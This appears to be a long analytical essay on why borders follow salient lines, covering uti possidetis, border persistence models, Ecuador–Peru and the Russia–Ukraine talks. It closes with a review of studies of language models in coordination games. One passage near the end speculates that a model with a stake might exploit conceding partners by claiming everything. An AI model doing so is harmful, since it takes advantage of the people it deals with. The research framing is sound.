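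Lines that people remembered but no longer used can help separate the effect of salience from the effect of saved effort. In 1831, when Belgium separated from the Netherlands, European diplomats decided that the Dutch should have the territory the Dutch Republic had held in 1790, with minor adjustments. The republic had ceased to exist in 1795, so reusing its frontier no longer saved anyone the work of setting up border posts, but all the diplomats could find it on a map.

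Carter and Goemans count both abandoned boundaries and boundaries still in use as precedents. If governments chose abandoned boundaries nearly as often when both were available, that would favour salience, because low running costs can't explain choosing an abandoned one. If governments almost always chose boundaries still in use, low running costs would be the better explanation. But a boundary still in use is normally also the better known of the two, so this result would not rule out salience.

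### Great powers

Powerful governments may prefer administrative lines regardless of what the local parties expect. In *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (2004), the political scientist James Fearon argued that the major powers have kept an implicit bargain since the 1950s not to change borders by force. In his account, each holds back because others might follow and leave it worse off. He compared the bargain to an arms control agreement and opposed dividing countries case by case to end civil wars, because this would undermine it.

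The bargain explains why the major powers oppose new borders in general, but it explains less well why they accept provincial lines when a state is breaking up anyway. An essay published by CIRSD, a policy institute in Belgrade, says the dominant powers set the rules for recognizing new states, under which former colonies gained recognition only within their existing administrative boundaries. Those rules excluded the Igbo of Biafra, who tried to leave Nigeria in 1967.

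Great powers have reason to coordinate on which borders they recognize. If one recognizes a state in its old provincial borders and another in borders based on language, they may end up supporting opposite sides in a war. They can all choose the provincial boundary without first agreeing on a map. Salience may therefore matter mainly to the governments that recognize a border, and less to the people fighting over it.

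In Bosnia, outsiders supported different lines at different stages. In 1991, European politicians and diplomats insisted on keeping the boundaries between the Yugoslav republics. After war broke out in Bosnia, military officers gained influence over the negotiations, and the 1995 settlement kept Bosnia's outer border but divided the country internally along ethnic lines. Boonen, who interviewed negotiators, concludes that the outcome depended on which profession had more influence. The diplomats feared that changing borders would encourage separatists elsewhere, while the officers wanted lines that forces could hold. The internal line mostly followed the front where the armies had stopped, so the officers also had a conspicuous line to use.

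### Which regions may leave

A central government facing a separatist movement often worries that letting one region go will encourage others. Griffiths (2015), in *Between Dissolution and Blood*, argues that the government can use administrative categories to limit the precedent. A region with a unique administrative status has a much better chance of leaving peacefully, because few others can claim the same position. A large state with several levels of government can also release every unit at one level and refuse units at all other levels.

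The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up along the borders of their top-level republics. These republics became independent, but Chechnya and Kosovo, which ranked below them, did not gain recognition at the same time. If Russia had recognized Chechnya in 1991, its other autonomous republics could have asked for the same treatment. A government that recognizes only top-level units can tell all lower units that they do not qualify.

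In a 2017 essay, Griffiths describes this as a question of "who counts?" and points out that decolonisation followed the same pattern. Colonies at the top administrative level of an overseas empire could become independent. E-International Relations' *The State of Secession in International Politics* adds that this applied however arbitrarily the empire had created them. It also describes the term "dissolution", which governments used for the Soviet and Yugoslav cases, as a legal barrier between those cases and other separatist claims.

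If Griffiths is right, some of Carter and Goemans's matches may have little to do with bargaining over a line. Suppose there are 100 separatist movements, and 50 have their own province. If central governments let 20 of those 50 leave but only 3 of the others, 20 of the 23 new borders (87%) follow provincial lines. A dataset of new borders would make provincial lines look like a popular choice, even though the central governments had only decided which movements to let go. To detect this, a researcher would have to include movements that failed.

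Griffiths's theory works best for peaceful separations. Syracuse University's *Secession in the US* (2025) lists the conditions that nearly always accompany them: a distinct nation, concentrated in one region, with clear internal borders and a special administrative status. Czechia and Slovakia met all of these. But about half of separatist efforts end in violence. The theory also explains little about the 80 transfers that created no new state, 46 of which matched a precedent, because in those cases no central government was choosing which of its provinces could leave.

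Central governments also have reasons to prefer a salient line. A government that lets every republic leave needs the remaining regions to believe it will let no others go, much as a retreating army needs its enemy to believe it will make a stand at the river. A rule that only republics may leave is easier to believe than a list of favoured regions, because the regions ranked just below republics are a different kind of administrative unit.

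### A less uniform history

Boonen objects that governments have used old boundaries much less consistently than modern courts imply. In Spanish America in the 1820s, uti possidetis at first confirmed whatever land each new government actually held after the fighting. Leaders could form states from viceroyalties, provinces, the districts of colonial high courts or combinations of these. After independence, the new states often adjusted their borders by trading land or following natural features. After the First World War, negotiators in Europe gave much more weight to nationality, as in Upper Silesia.

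Boonen traces the modern preference for existing boundaries mainly to the years after the Second World War. Violence followed the partitions of India and Palestine along communal lines, and diplomats concluded that separating peoples was dangerous. African leaders then kept their colonial borders, partly because nearly all of them governed many ethnic groups and feared that one change would lead to others. In her view, officials adopted administrative lines because of these fears, not because the lines were familiar to everyone.

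This history counts against the claim that administrative boundaries always stand out, but less against the narrower claim that they stand out to people who have come to expect them. An official in 1919 who had just heard President Woodrow Wilson promise self-determination would have expected others to propose ethnic lines, while an official in 1991 would have expected the boundaries of republics. The fears Boonen describes could explain how officials came to expect republic boundaries, and that expectation could then explain why later negotiators accepted such boundaries even when they didn't share the fears.

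Boonen also gives older examples that fit Carter and Goemans's argument well. Britain accepted American independence within borders that dated from 1763, and Spain recognized the seven northern provinces of the Low Countries in 1648. In both cases governments followed an existing line long before anyone treated uti possidetis as a general rule for new states.

Some of the exceptions she lists broke the legal rule but did not require a completely new line across inhabited land. The British-administered territories of Northern and Southern Cameroons joined different countries, and the Gilbert and Ellice Islands, a single British colony in the Pacific, became two countries. In both cases, the inhabitants' votes overrode the rule about which unit should become a state. But Britain had already been running the two Cameroons territories separately, and the islanders only had to divide one group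 of islands from another.

The Spanish American cases are more of a problem for the theory, because an old boundary is a good focal point only if both sides have the same one in mind. Governments could choose between the boundaries of a viceroyalty and those of a province, and between the boundaries of 1810, 1821, 1826 or 1880. Modern law removes much of this choice by specifying the highest administrative level and the date of independence, but nineteenth-century governments had more freedom to use whichever version suited them. Peru settled its border with Brazil according to the land each country actually held, but relied on uti possidetis for its border with Ecuador.

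## Why some borders last and older lines reopen others

Uti possidetis gave Peru a legal argument against Ecuador, but the two countries still fought over their border in 1941, 1981 and 1995.

Two governments can choose a line and still fail to keep it. Each has to expect the other to accept the line once for it to be chosen, but for it to last, each has to prefer leaving it alone every year afterwards, including years when the neighbour is weak or distracted.

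### What it takes to keep a border

Suppose a government could seize a district from its neighbour. The government would gain G once, but from the next year on the two countries would be in conflict, and the government would lose L a year compared with peace. L includes soldiers' lives, lost trade and any sanctions.

Governments usually care less about later losses than about immediate ones. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures this. A loss next year counts δ times as much as the same loss now, a loss the year after counts δ² times as much, and so on. The total cost of the conflict is therefore δL + δ²L + δ³L + …, which adds up to δL/(1 − δ). The government respects the border only if

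G ≤ δL/(1 − δ)

If G is 10 and L is 2, the border holds as long as δ is at least 10/12, or about 0.83. When δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18, which is more than G, so the government leaves the district alone. When δ is 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 2 / 0.2 = 8, which is less than G, so the government does better by seizing the district.

A leader's δ can be low for political reasons. If a ruler whose δ would otherwise be 0.9 has a 10% chance of losing power each year and doesn't care what happens after that, the effective δ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The total loss then falls to about 8.5, and the border fails even if the other government is perfectly patient, because both sides have to meet the condition.

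Salience doesn't appear in the formula, and in principle any line could meet the condition. But a seizure leads to conflict only if the neighbour notices it and responds. A government can't claim that it sent an army across a river by mistake. If it pushes forward a little along a vague line, though, there may be only a 50% chance of a response, which would reduce the expected loss from 18 to 9.

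The formula also assumes that the conflict never ends. Conflict harms the victim too, so after a few years the victim may accept the loss. If the conflict lasts five years, the seizer's total loss at δ = 0.9 is only 7.4, which is less than the gain from the seizure. The conflict would have to last at least eight years to deter the seizure.

### How a border becomes harder to move

In *Rules over Real Estate* (2005), the political scientist Beth Simmons treats an agreed border as an institution that benefits both sides. Traders, lenders and landowners know whose courts will enforce a contract, so doing business across the line is less risky. She found that countries with a territorial dispute traded less with each other than they otherwise would have. Hostility between governments may explain some of the missing trade, since it could lead them to dispute land and also to discourage trade.

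If reopening a border reduces trade, then L grows as trade grows. Suppose trade raises L from 2 to 3. At δ = 0.8, the total loss rises from 8 to 12, so a gain of 10 is no longer enough to make reopening the border worthwhile.

Administration and habit help preserve a border partly by lowering G. A district's land titles, pensions, school exams and power lines all belong to one country's systems. Another government that seizes the district has to replace these systems or connect them to its own, and there is more to replace the longer the border has stood. It also has to govern people who think of themselves as citizens of another country.

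People organize their lives around even a friendly border. In *National Borders Matter* (1995), the economist John McCallum found that Canadian provinces traded about 20 times as much with each other as with American states of similar size and distance. Later estimates are much smaller but still substantial. This complicates Simmons's argument, because a border that reduces trade between two economies also leaves them with less trade to lose. A border can also last without much trade. The Korean armistice line has lasted since 1953 with very little trade across it, presumably because both sides expect a new war to be terrible.

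Carter and Goemans's *The Temporal Dynamics of New International Borders* (2014) studies how the risk of conflict over a new border changes as the border ages. The average risk among undisputed borders can fall over time even if no border becomes safer, because fragile borders tend to have disputes sooner. Suppose there are 100 new borders. Fifty are fragile, with a 20% chance of a dispute each year, and fifty are solid, with a 1% chance. The average risk in the first year is 10.5%. After ten years, about 5 of the fragile borders and 45 of the solid ones are still free of disputes, and their average risk is about 3%. To show that trade and habit protect borders, a researcher would need to follow the same borders over time and see whether the risk falls faster where these ties grow faster.

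### Old European borders and later claims

Habits that formed around a border can outlast it. Abramson and Carter (2016), in *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, asked whether borders that had disappeared still influenced where governments formally claimed land that another state held. They mapped European borders from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 to the start of the French Revolution, then compared them with claims made after the Congress of Vienna, which redrew the map of Europe in 1815.

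The gap between the two periods makes it easier to tell cause from effect, because a claim made in 1860 can't have caused a border in 1720. Hundreds of small states also disappeared during the Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars, so many of the old lines no longer had a government that could enforce them.

Their main measure, Historical Border Variability, scores each area by how much its borders varied during the earlier period. A high score means later governments had competing precedents to cite.

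Abramson and Carter found that these competing precedents strongly shaped where territorial claims emerged. Claims were more common and came sooner in areas dense with old borders. According to the appendix to *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes*, the old borders played an important role until at least the end of the Cold War, when the most recent of them was about two centuries old.

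Abramson and Carter concluded that governments had an incentive to claim land along old borders because of what they call persistent coordination effects. Old borders and new claims could also cluster in the same places without the borders having any influence, since rulers in 1700 and governments in 1900 both fought over fertile plains, rich towns and mountain passes. Abramson and Carter therefore measured the value of the land as well as its border history, and tested whether old borders mattered more where the land was more valuable. They concluded that resources and strategic position alone don't explain the incentive to claim land along old borders.

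Here, a coordination effect is a pattern of life that grew up around a border and outlasted it. Poland's railways, for example, are still denser in the areas that Prussia and then Germany ruled until the First World War. Roads, markets, laws and loyalties can follow an old line in the same way. A government that takes land exactly up to that line gets a district whose parts are already connected, while a line 10 km to either side would split such a district.

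Violence could also explain the pattern, if places with many old borders are places where armies often clash. A mediation analysis in the appendix, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, found that the effect of the old borders did not pass through militarized disputes. Another check removed claims that significantly overlapped with earlier ones. Otherwise a region such as Alsace, which France and Germany each took from the other, could count several times and distort the result.

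These checks can't rule out everything that rulers valued but nobody measured, such as a shrine or a family title. The findings are also about territorial claims, many of which never lead to a seizure. A government may make a claim to appeal to voters at home, with no plan to act on it.

### Ecuador and Peru

Ecuador and Peru had two old Spanish lines to choose from. In 1563 the Spanish crown created a high court at Quito whose district reached into the Amazon basin. In 1802 it transferred much of that Amazonian land to the Viceroyalty of Peru. After independence, Ecuador relied on the 1563 decree and Peru on the 1802 decree, so both governments could say they were respecting the colonial boundary. Ecuador also argued that the 1802 decree had transferred only military and church affairs.

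Peru won the war of 1941, and a protocol signed at Rio de Janeiro in January 1942 gave it most of the disputed land. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and the United States guaranteed the agreement. In the remote Cordillera del Cóndor, the protocol placed the border on the watershed between the Zamora and Santiago rivers. An American aerial survey completed in 1947 showed that the Cenepa River ran between them much further than anyone had thought, so there were two watersheds where the protocol assumed one, much as in Patagonia.

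Ecuador stopped marking the border, leaving about 78 km without pillars, and in 1960 its president declared the whole protocol void. A mistake about one ridge had let Ecuador return to its much larger claim from 1563. Ecuador and Peru fought in the area in 1981 and 1995. Some people hoped to find gold in these mountains, but it is hard to explain three wars by the value of forested ridges with almost no roads.

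The 1998 settlement largely kept the line Peru had defended. Ecuador received one square kilometre at Tiwinza, where some of its soldiers had died, as private property under Peruvian sovereignty. It also got navigation rights on the Amazon. Trade between the two countries grew several times over in the following years, as we would expect from Simmons's argument, though trade was growing across the region.

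### Why several old lines are worse than one

Abramson and Carter's result is compatible with the earlier finding that new borders along old lines led to fewer disputes, because the effect of old lines depends on how many are remembered. A single remembered boundary makes a border more stable because each government expects the other to return to it. When there are several, the border is less stable because each government can pick the one that gives it the most land and honestly call it historic. Schelling's parachutists had the same difficulty when their map showed many crossroads.

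Older lines also change the persistence condition. Suppose the border in the 100 km valley is at km 50, but a treaty two generations ago put it at km 60. The western government considers seizing land worth 10. If its army stopped at km 57, the eastern government would have no reason to believe that the west wanted only 7 km, and would keep fighting. With δ = 0.9 and L = 2, the western government loses 18 in an endless conflict, which is more than the land is worth, so the seizure would leave it worse off.

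If the army stops at km 60 instead, everyone can see that the western government wanted the old treaty line. The eastern government may still fight, but it can accept km 60 later without expecting to be pushed back to km 70. If it accepts after five years, the western government has lost only 7.4 and gained 10. The old line has made the seizure worthwhile by giving the conflict an obvious place to end. If another treaty once put the border at km 41, the eastern government has the same temptation, and each government also has to worry that the other will act first.

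Moving a border to correct an old injustice therefore has a hidden drawback, because it leaves one more line for a later government to cite. Researchers will miss this if they record only whether a border follows an old line. Neither Carter and Goemans nor Boonen counted how many other old lines lay nearby, which may partly explain why they reached opposite conclusions about whether existing lines keep the peace.

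A border can last even if it has moved several times before. Alsace changed hands between France and Germany in 1871, 1918, 1940 and 1945, and Germany has not asked for it back since. The two countries now trade so much, and a German government would gain so little from the land, that the old lines hardly matter.

### Great powers and the law

Other governments can add to L. If the major powers keep Fearon's implicit bargain not to change borders by force, and also discourage smaller states from doing so, a government that seizes a district risks losing aid, trade and allies as well as fighting its neighbour. Suppose half of the annual loss of 2 comes from these outside powers. If a crisis of their own distracts them for long enough, L falls to 1. The total loss at δ = 0.9 is then 9, so a government would gain from seizing a district worth 10, even though nothing has changed between the two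 neighbours.

In *Systemic Instability and the Emergence of Border Disputes*, Abramson and Carter (2021) identified and measured five main sources of instability among the great powers. They found that governments made most European territorial claims when the region's great powers were in crisis, as in 1848 or 1870. The claimants were often not involved in the crisis. Italy, for instance, took Rome in September 1870, after France had withdrawn the troops protecting the pope because it needed them against Prussia.

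The older borders mattered only when the great powers were busy elsewhere, so a line from 1720 could go unused for decades before influencing where a government made its claim. Abramson and Carter also found that claims cluster around crises outside Europe. The 1941 war between Peru and Ecuador fits this pattern, and so does its settlement. The guarantors met at Rio weeks after Pearl Harbor, when the United States badly wanted the Americas united.

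Distraction may not be the whole reason for the claims made in 1848. That year's revolutions brought nationalists to power in several capitals, and they might have claimed land even if Austria had been free to stop them. Cases like Rome are better evidence that distraction matters, because the Italian government had wanted the city for years and took it when the French left.

A bargain among major powers also has to be worth keeping for each of them. Hintson and Schultz built a model of governments that each have possible claims against others and hold back for fear of opening a "Pandora's box". Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium in this model, but only under quite restrictive conditions, and it is never the only equilibrium. Governments could therefore respect each other's borders in one decade and not in the next, even if their interests hadn't changed, because they stopped expecting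 restraint from each other. Public declarations, such as the one African governments made at Cairo in 1964, may help even though they don't punish anyone, because each government learns what the others expect.

Small seizures seem to test the restraint on conquest most often. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) found that attempts to conquer whole states had become very rare, while attempts to seize small areas continued. Governments may attempt small seizures because they expect that nobody will go to war over an island or a border post.

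Law can help two governments agree on a line. In *Bringing Law to the Table* (2013), the political scientists Huth, Croco and Appel argue that law provides a focal point in negotiations when the relevant principles are clear and favour one side. They studied territorial disputes since 1945 and found that governments were more likely to settle when one had a clear legal advantage. Similarly, players in the bargaining table experiments agreed more often when each disc was closer to one of them. A clear legal title connects the land with one party, so both know who is supposed to give way.

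The law did little to settle the border dispute between Ecuador and Peru for most of a century, because each country could cite a decree. A stronger legal claim also doesn't guarantee that a country can keep the land. Ukraine has a very strong legal claim to its borders, but Russia has been fighting Ukraine for years.

### Four lines in Ukraine

Ukraine became independent in 1991 within the boundaries of the old Ukrainian Soviet republic, and Russia accepted that border in treaties signed in 1997 and 2003. In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea. In 2022 it invaded the rest of the country and declared that it had also annexed the Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions.

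Russia was Ukraine's largest single trading partner before 2014, but trade didn't prevent Russia from annexing Crimea that year. An older line was available there, since Crimea had belonged to the Russian Soviet republic until 1954. Russian leaders seem to have expected a short war when they invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the persistence condition, a government that wrongly expects a short conflict behaves like one that doesn't care about the future.

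Four conspicuous lines now compete as places where the war could stop.

| Line | Why it stands out | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 border | Former Soviet republic boundary, which most governments still recognize | Ukraine keeps its legal claim, and Russia rejects it |
| Front line | The armies are there | Ukraine offers a ceasefire on it, and Russia refuses |
| Donetsk regional boundary | Administrative boundary, familiar from every map of Ukraine | Russia demands that Ukraine withdraw to it, and Ukraine refuses |
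| Dnipro River | Ukraine's largest river and a former border | Not a central issue in the talks |

President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 29 November 2026 that Ukraine was ready to stop fighting along the current front line. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says* reports that the front had changed very little in two years. Ukraine had recently retaken 277 square kilometres in the north of the Donetsk region. President Donald Trump called the offer progress, but *Trump sees Zelensky's ceasefire stance as 'progress'*, also in The Kyiv Independent, reports that Ukraine had argued for such a ceasefire since 2025 and that Russia had repeatedly refused.

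If neither army can move the other far, Schelling's argument implies that they will stop at some conspicuous line, and the front line is the most obvious one. Russia and Ukraine may not have stopped there partly because their governments disagree about what continued fighting will bring. The Czech news site EuroZprávy.cz reported in *Druhý den mírových jednání* that Zelensky accused Russian negotiators of telling the Americans that Russia held much more of the Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk regions) than it did. A government that expects to capture the rest soon, or can persuade others that it will, has less reason to accept the front line.

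Russia wants the rest of Donetsk, up to the region's administrative border. Zoria (2026), in *Day one in Abu Dhabi*, described the demand as unchanged when talks resumed on 10 November. The Irish Times' *Inside negotiators' search for compromise on Ukraine territory* (2026) describes this land as a strip about 80 km long and 64 km wide between the front and that border. *Discuțiile de pace de la Abu Dhabi bat pasul pe loc*, in the Romanian newspaper Gândul, puts the uncaptured land in both regions at about 5,180 square kilometres. That is less than 1% of Ukraine, while Russia already holds about 19%, according to Infokava's *Zelensky offers a ceasefire along the front line*.

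The demand follows a line that Soviet administrators drew, and Russian troops have already crossed it into part of the neighbouring Dnipropetrovsk region. This is decent evidence that administrative boundaries shape what governments ask for. But Russia says it has annexed all of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson too, and the dispute at the talks has been mainly about the Donbas, so the regional boundary alone can't explain why Russia insists on it in one place more than another.

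The strip also matters militarily. Oleksandr Merezhko, who heads the foreign affairs committee of Ukraine's parliament, objects in Report's *Ukrainian officials reject latest Donbas proposal from US* (2026) that Ukraine would be giving up its fortified districts. Rider and Owsiak explain in *A Theory of Borders and Rivalry Initiation* (2021) why disputes over such land are hard to settle. If a territory affects the balance of power, whoever receives it may be strong enough to demand more later, and can't credibly promise not to.

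Suppose Russia would gain 10 by attacking again after a ceasefire, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. If Ukraine keeps the fortified towns, an attack costs Russia 2 a year from the following year, or 18 in total after discounting, so the ceasefire holds. If Russia gets the towns, as it would under the regional boundary, an attack might cost it only 1 a year, or 9 in total, and the ceasefire fails. The two governments could therefore agree on the regional boundary, which everyone can find on a map, and still be unable to maintain it.

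Negotiators have tried to combine the lines by giving each side part of what it wants. A 28-point American plan of November 2025 would have put the strip under Russian control but kept Russian military forces out. A Kremlin adviser said Russia could accept a demilitarized zone if its police or National Guard patrolled it. In February 2026 American negotiators suggested a joint civilian administration, which Ukrainian officials called unrealistic. Zelensky had suggested in December that Ukraine would pull back only if Russia pulled back an equal distance. An equal withdrawal is an obvious rule, like an equal split of money, and it wouldn't require either side to accept the other's line. But The Irish Times reports that by February the Ukrainians were discussing a partial Russian withdrawal that might not be symmetrical.

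In November 2026, according to EuroZprávy.cz, the American envoys proposed redrawing the boundaries of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions to match the front line. Russia could then have announced that it held the whole Donbas without either army having to move. Ukraine would have kept the towns it was defending, which would have become part of another region. The envoys were trying to turn two competing focal lines, the regional boundary and the front line, into one.

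Ukraine rejected the U.S. proposal to redraw the borders of Donetsk and Luhansk along the front. A Ukrainian source quoted in Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026) said that Ukraine would never recognize Russia's occupation, even de facto. Yet Ukraine was already willing to stop fighting on the same line, because a ceasefire would leave the 1991 border as the legal one. Redrawing the regions would have changed Ukrainian law to match what Russia had conquered. Ukraine's government seems to treat the 1991 border as the line it must not give up. Zelensky also warned that if Ukraine offered land for peace, Putin might try to "go further", which is Schelling's reasoning about a negotiator who drops from 50% to 49%.

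The Dnipro would be the natural choice of border for someone who knew only Ukraine's physical map. It runs through the middle of the country, and a truce in 1667 made it most of the border between Poland and Russia in Ukraine, which lasted until 1793. It has also separated the armies in much of the Kherson region since Russia withdrew across it in November 2022. But as a border for the whole country, it would give Russia Kharkiv, Poltava and the eastern half of Kyiv, none of which Russia holds. Ukraine would rather keep fighting than accept that, and Russia has shown no ability to take so much land. The Dnipro is therefore a salient line but not an equilibrium, except in the south, where it matches what each army can hold.

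Any line the two governments choose will have to last. Raufoglu's *Trump Calls Zelenskyy's Cease-Fire Proposal 'Progress' As Ukraine Talks Set To Intensify* quotes Thomas Melia, a former American official, warning against a ceasefire without monitoring or consequences for violations. Monitoring makes it more likely that someone notices an encroachment. Consequences raise L, and an alliance would raise it more. Axadle's *Zelensky Says US Proposed Ukraine Cede Territory for NATO Membership* reports that American negotiators asked in November whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas if it could join NATO. Zelensky repeated that he wasn't prepared to surrender territory, but said he would put the question to a referendum if Ukraine received a full package of security guarantees, military funding and reconstruction money.

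Membership could protect even a line that is hard to defend, because Russia would have to expect a war with the whole alliance if it crossed that line. But membership is also one of the things Russia most wants to prevent. *Zelensky has rejected at least five peace proposals since 2022*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, reports that Russia's chief negotiator called the European security system the central issue at the November talks. If that is true, Russia may refuse any proposed border until it gets concessions on European security.

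A ceasefire on the front would also add another old line. Eastern Ukraine already has the 1991 border, the regional boundaries and the line that separated Ukrainian forces from Russian-backed separatists between 2015 and 2022. If the fighting stops without a treaty, a later government on either side will have several lines to cite in a territorial claim. Abramson and Carter's results suggest it would be most likely to make such a claim while the great powers are busy with a crisis elsewhere.

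## What language models choose when they must match without communicating

Negotiators from Russia and Ukraine can all find the Donetsk regional boundary because they use the same maps. Language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, have also learned from writing about such maps. But different options may stand out to a model than to people or to another model. Since 2024, several research groups have tested this, mostly with puzzles like Schelling's.

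### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the 28 questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, each worth ten points. The models received one of the three instructions from the human study (pick, guess or coordinate), with another language model in place of the human partner. The researchers ran each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options.

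Their main results come from seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: three of Meta's Llama models, two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. They tested a few commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, only as a supplement.

They used the coordination index from the human study, which measures how often two answers match. If a model answers "Saturday night" in 60 of its 90 runs and "Friday lunchtime" in 30, the index is (60 × 59 + 30 × 29) / (90 × 89), or about 0.55. Multiplying this by the number of options, five, gives a score of 2.75. On this scale, random choice would score 1 and perfect agreement 5. The table gives average scores on this scale, pooling the answers within each model family.

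| Instruction | People, Amsterdam | Llama | Qwen | People, Nottingham | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models did as well as people or better on most of these measures. But compared with picking freely, being told to match raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, and raised the model families' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of the models' agreement was already present when they picked freely. Two copies of a program that both favour chocolate will both choose it, even if neither takes the other into account.

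Shared habits help less when different models must match each other. If every Llama run answered "Saturday night" and every Qwen run answered "Friday lunchtime", each family would score 5 alone, but an equal mixture would score about 2.5. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the models stayed competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but fell clearly behind on the Nottingham ones, both when guessing and when trying to match. They write that people also beat the separate families on the Nottingham questions, but the Llama scores in their table don't fit that claim. It is safer to conclude that models of one family match each other better than a mixed group does.

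### What stood out to the models

Some of the largest gaps between people and models came from questions that people found easy. When asked to choose a prize from champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. From a list of four American states and Ontario, people chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first.

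When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people usually chose 2000. Many models chose 1979, apparently because it is the only prime number on the list. That rule works if both parties look for primes, but few people would expect a stranger to notice that 1979 is prime. Schelling made the same point about the centre of gravity of an irregular plain.

Aharon and colleagues sorted the Nottingham answers by type. GPT-oss-120B's answers were concentrated on central options, which have the rest of the list arranged roughly symmetrically around them, while people used a wider mix of cues.

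More reasoning didn't reliably help. The GPT-oss models can write out short, medium or long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the longer settings sometimes lowered their scores. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then took the first option. Taking the first option works for two parties who see the list in the same order. But if the three random orders begin with three different options, a model that always takes the first one spreads its 90 answers evenly over three options and scores about 1.6.

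### Prompts that change what stands out

The researchers then added advice to the prompts, and one version recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. On the question about states, the models then almost always chose Ontario, the only place outside the United States, and on the question about prizes they favoured winning nothing. These answers resemble the ditch among nine rivers from the first section. The advice raised agreement on both questions, but across the whole Nottingham set it lowered the Qwen family's matching score from 2.14 to 1.69.

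A prompt about human culture worked much better. It told the model that it came from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a human from the same city, and that it should decide as someone from there would. With this prompt, the mixed group of models matched or beat people's scores in both cities. On the question about times of the week, nearly all the answers became "Saturday night".

This prompt changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change helped. It named a human partner instead of another model and gave every model the same home town. Qwen's score on the Nottingham questions rose by 0.48 when the model was only picking and by 0.17 when it was trying to match. The gain seems to come more from the shared character than from better reasoning about a partner. The prompt could also mislead models. With the longest reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 on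 the question about years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

Models that agree with each other as often as people do may still disagree with people. Aharon and colleagues tested this by mixing human answers with GPT-oss-120B's. When the task was to match, the mixed answers in Nottingham scored 0.87 lower than human answers alone with the plain prompt, and 0.49 lower with the cultural prompt. In Amsterdam, they scored 0.54 and 0.09 lower, respectively.

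The Nottingham score drops by 0.49 in an even mixture of people and models, even though only half the pairs consist of a person and a model. If the model matches itself as often as people match each other, the whole loss comes from those pairs. Their score must then be 0.98 below people's 2.18, or about 1.2, which is barely better than random choice. The same calculation for Amsterdam gives about 1.7. Each figure is approximate because it rests on samples of 50 answers, but a model's description of human culture evidently doesn't always match what people from Nottingham have in mind.

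### The Bargaining Table

In all these questions, both players wanted the same thing. Aharon and colleagues also used a game in which the players want different divisions. This game, the Bargaining Table, is a variant of the earlier game with discs and bases on a 9 × 9 board. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they name the same owner for a disc, that owner gets its value. If they name different owners, each player loses 20% of the disc's value.

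The first board in the experiment has three discs worth 3, one worth 2 and one worth 1. Giving each disc to the nearer base leaves each player with 6. If the player on the left also claims one of the other player's discs worth 3, and the other player doesn't give it up, the left player ends up with 5.4 and the other with 2.4. Any division that both players name is an equilibrium, because a player who departed from it alone would only create a penalty.

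Conceding a disc is risky, though, because if the other player has also given it up, the player takes the penalty for nothing. Giving up a disc is therefore worthwhile only if the other player is more than 86% likely to claim it. That threshold is nearly as high as the one in the human bargaining game with discs worth 10 and 1.

An earlier study had recorded 93 students playing ten such boards. Aharon and colleagues tested GPT-oss-120B and several simple programs against those recordings. The last column below is calculated from the payoffs. Two players who claimed everything would each lose 20.8, so the discs were worth 104 in total.

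| First player | First player's total | Total of the person on the other side | Share of disc value in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 36% |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 53% |
| Program trained to predict people | 36.1 | 16.0 | 36% |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearer base | 31.7 | 33.9 | 26% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 30% |

GPT-oss-120B played most like the program that follows closeness. It earned more than people did in the same position, and its human partners earned more too. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about as much for itself, but with the plain prompt its human partners averaged only 18.8, compared with 32.0 for the larger model's partners. Telling the larger model to maximize its own payoff hardly changed how it played, and its average payoff fell slightly, from 28.5 to 27.3.

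This is decent evidence that a model can find a division that connects each object with one party, even when it receives the board only as a list of coordinates. It is much weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had something to gain. The greedy program scored higher than GPT-oss-120B because the students gave up nearly half the value on the board and, since their choices were already recorded, couldn't retaliate. The points were also worth nothing to the model. In a real division, a party that cared about the outcome might notice that it gets more by claiming everything when its partner tends to concede.

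### Copies that prefer different outcomes

A model may coordinate more easily with an exact copy of itself, since both copies have the same habits. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), using 13 models and about 53,000 games. They told each model that the other player was running the same model, allowed no communication, and rotated the labels so that a habit of taking the first option wouldn't count as coordination. Eleven were small open-weight models, and the other two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were commercial.

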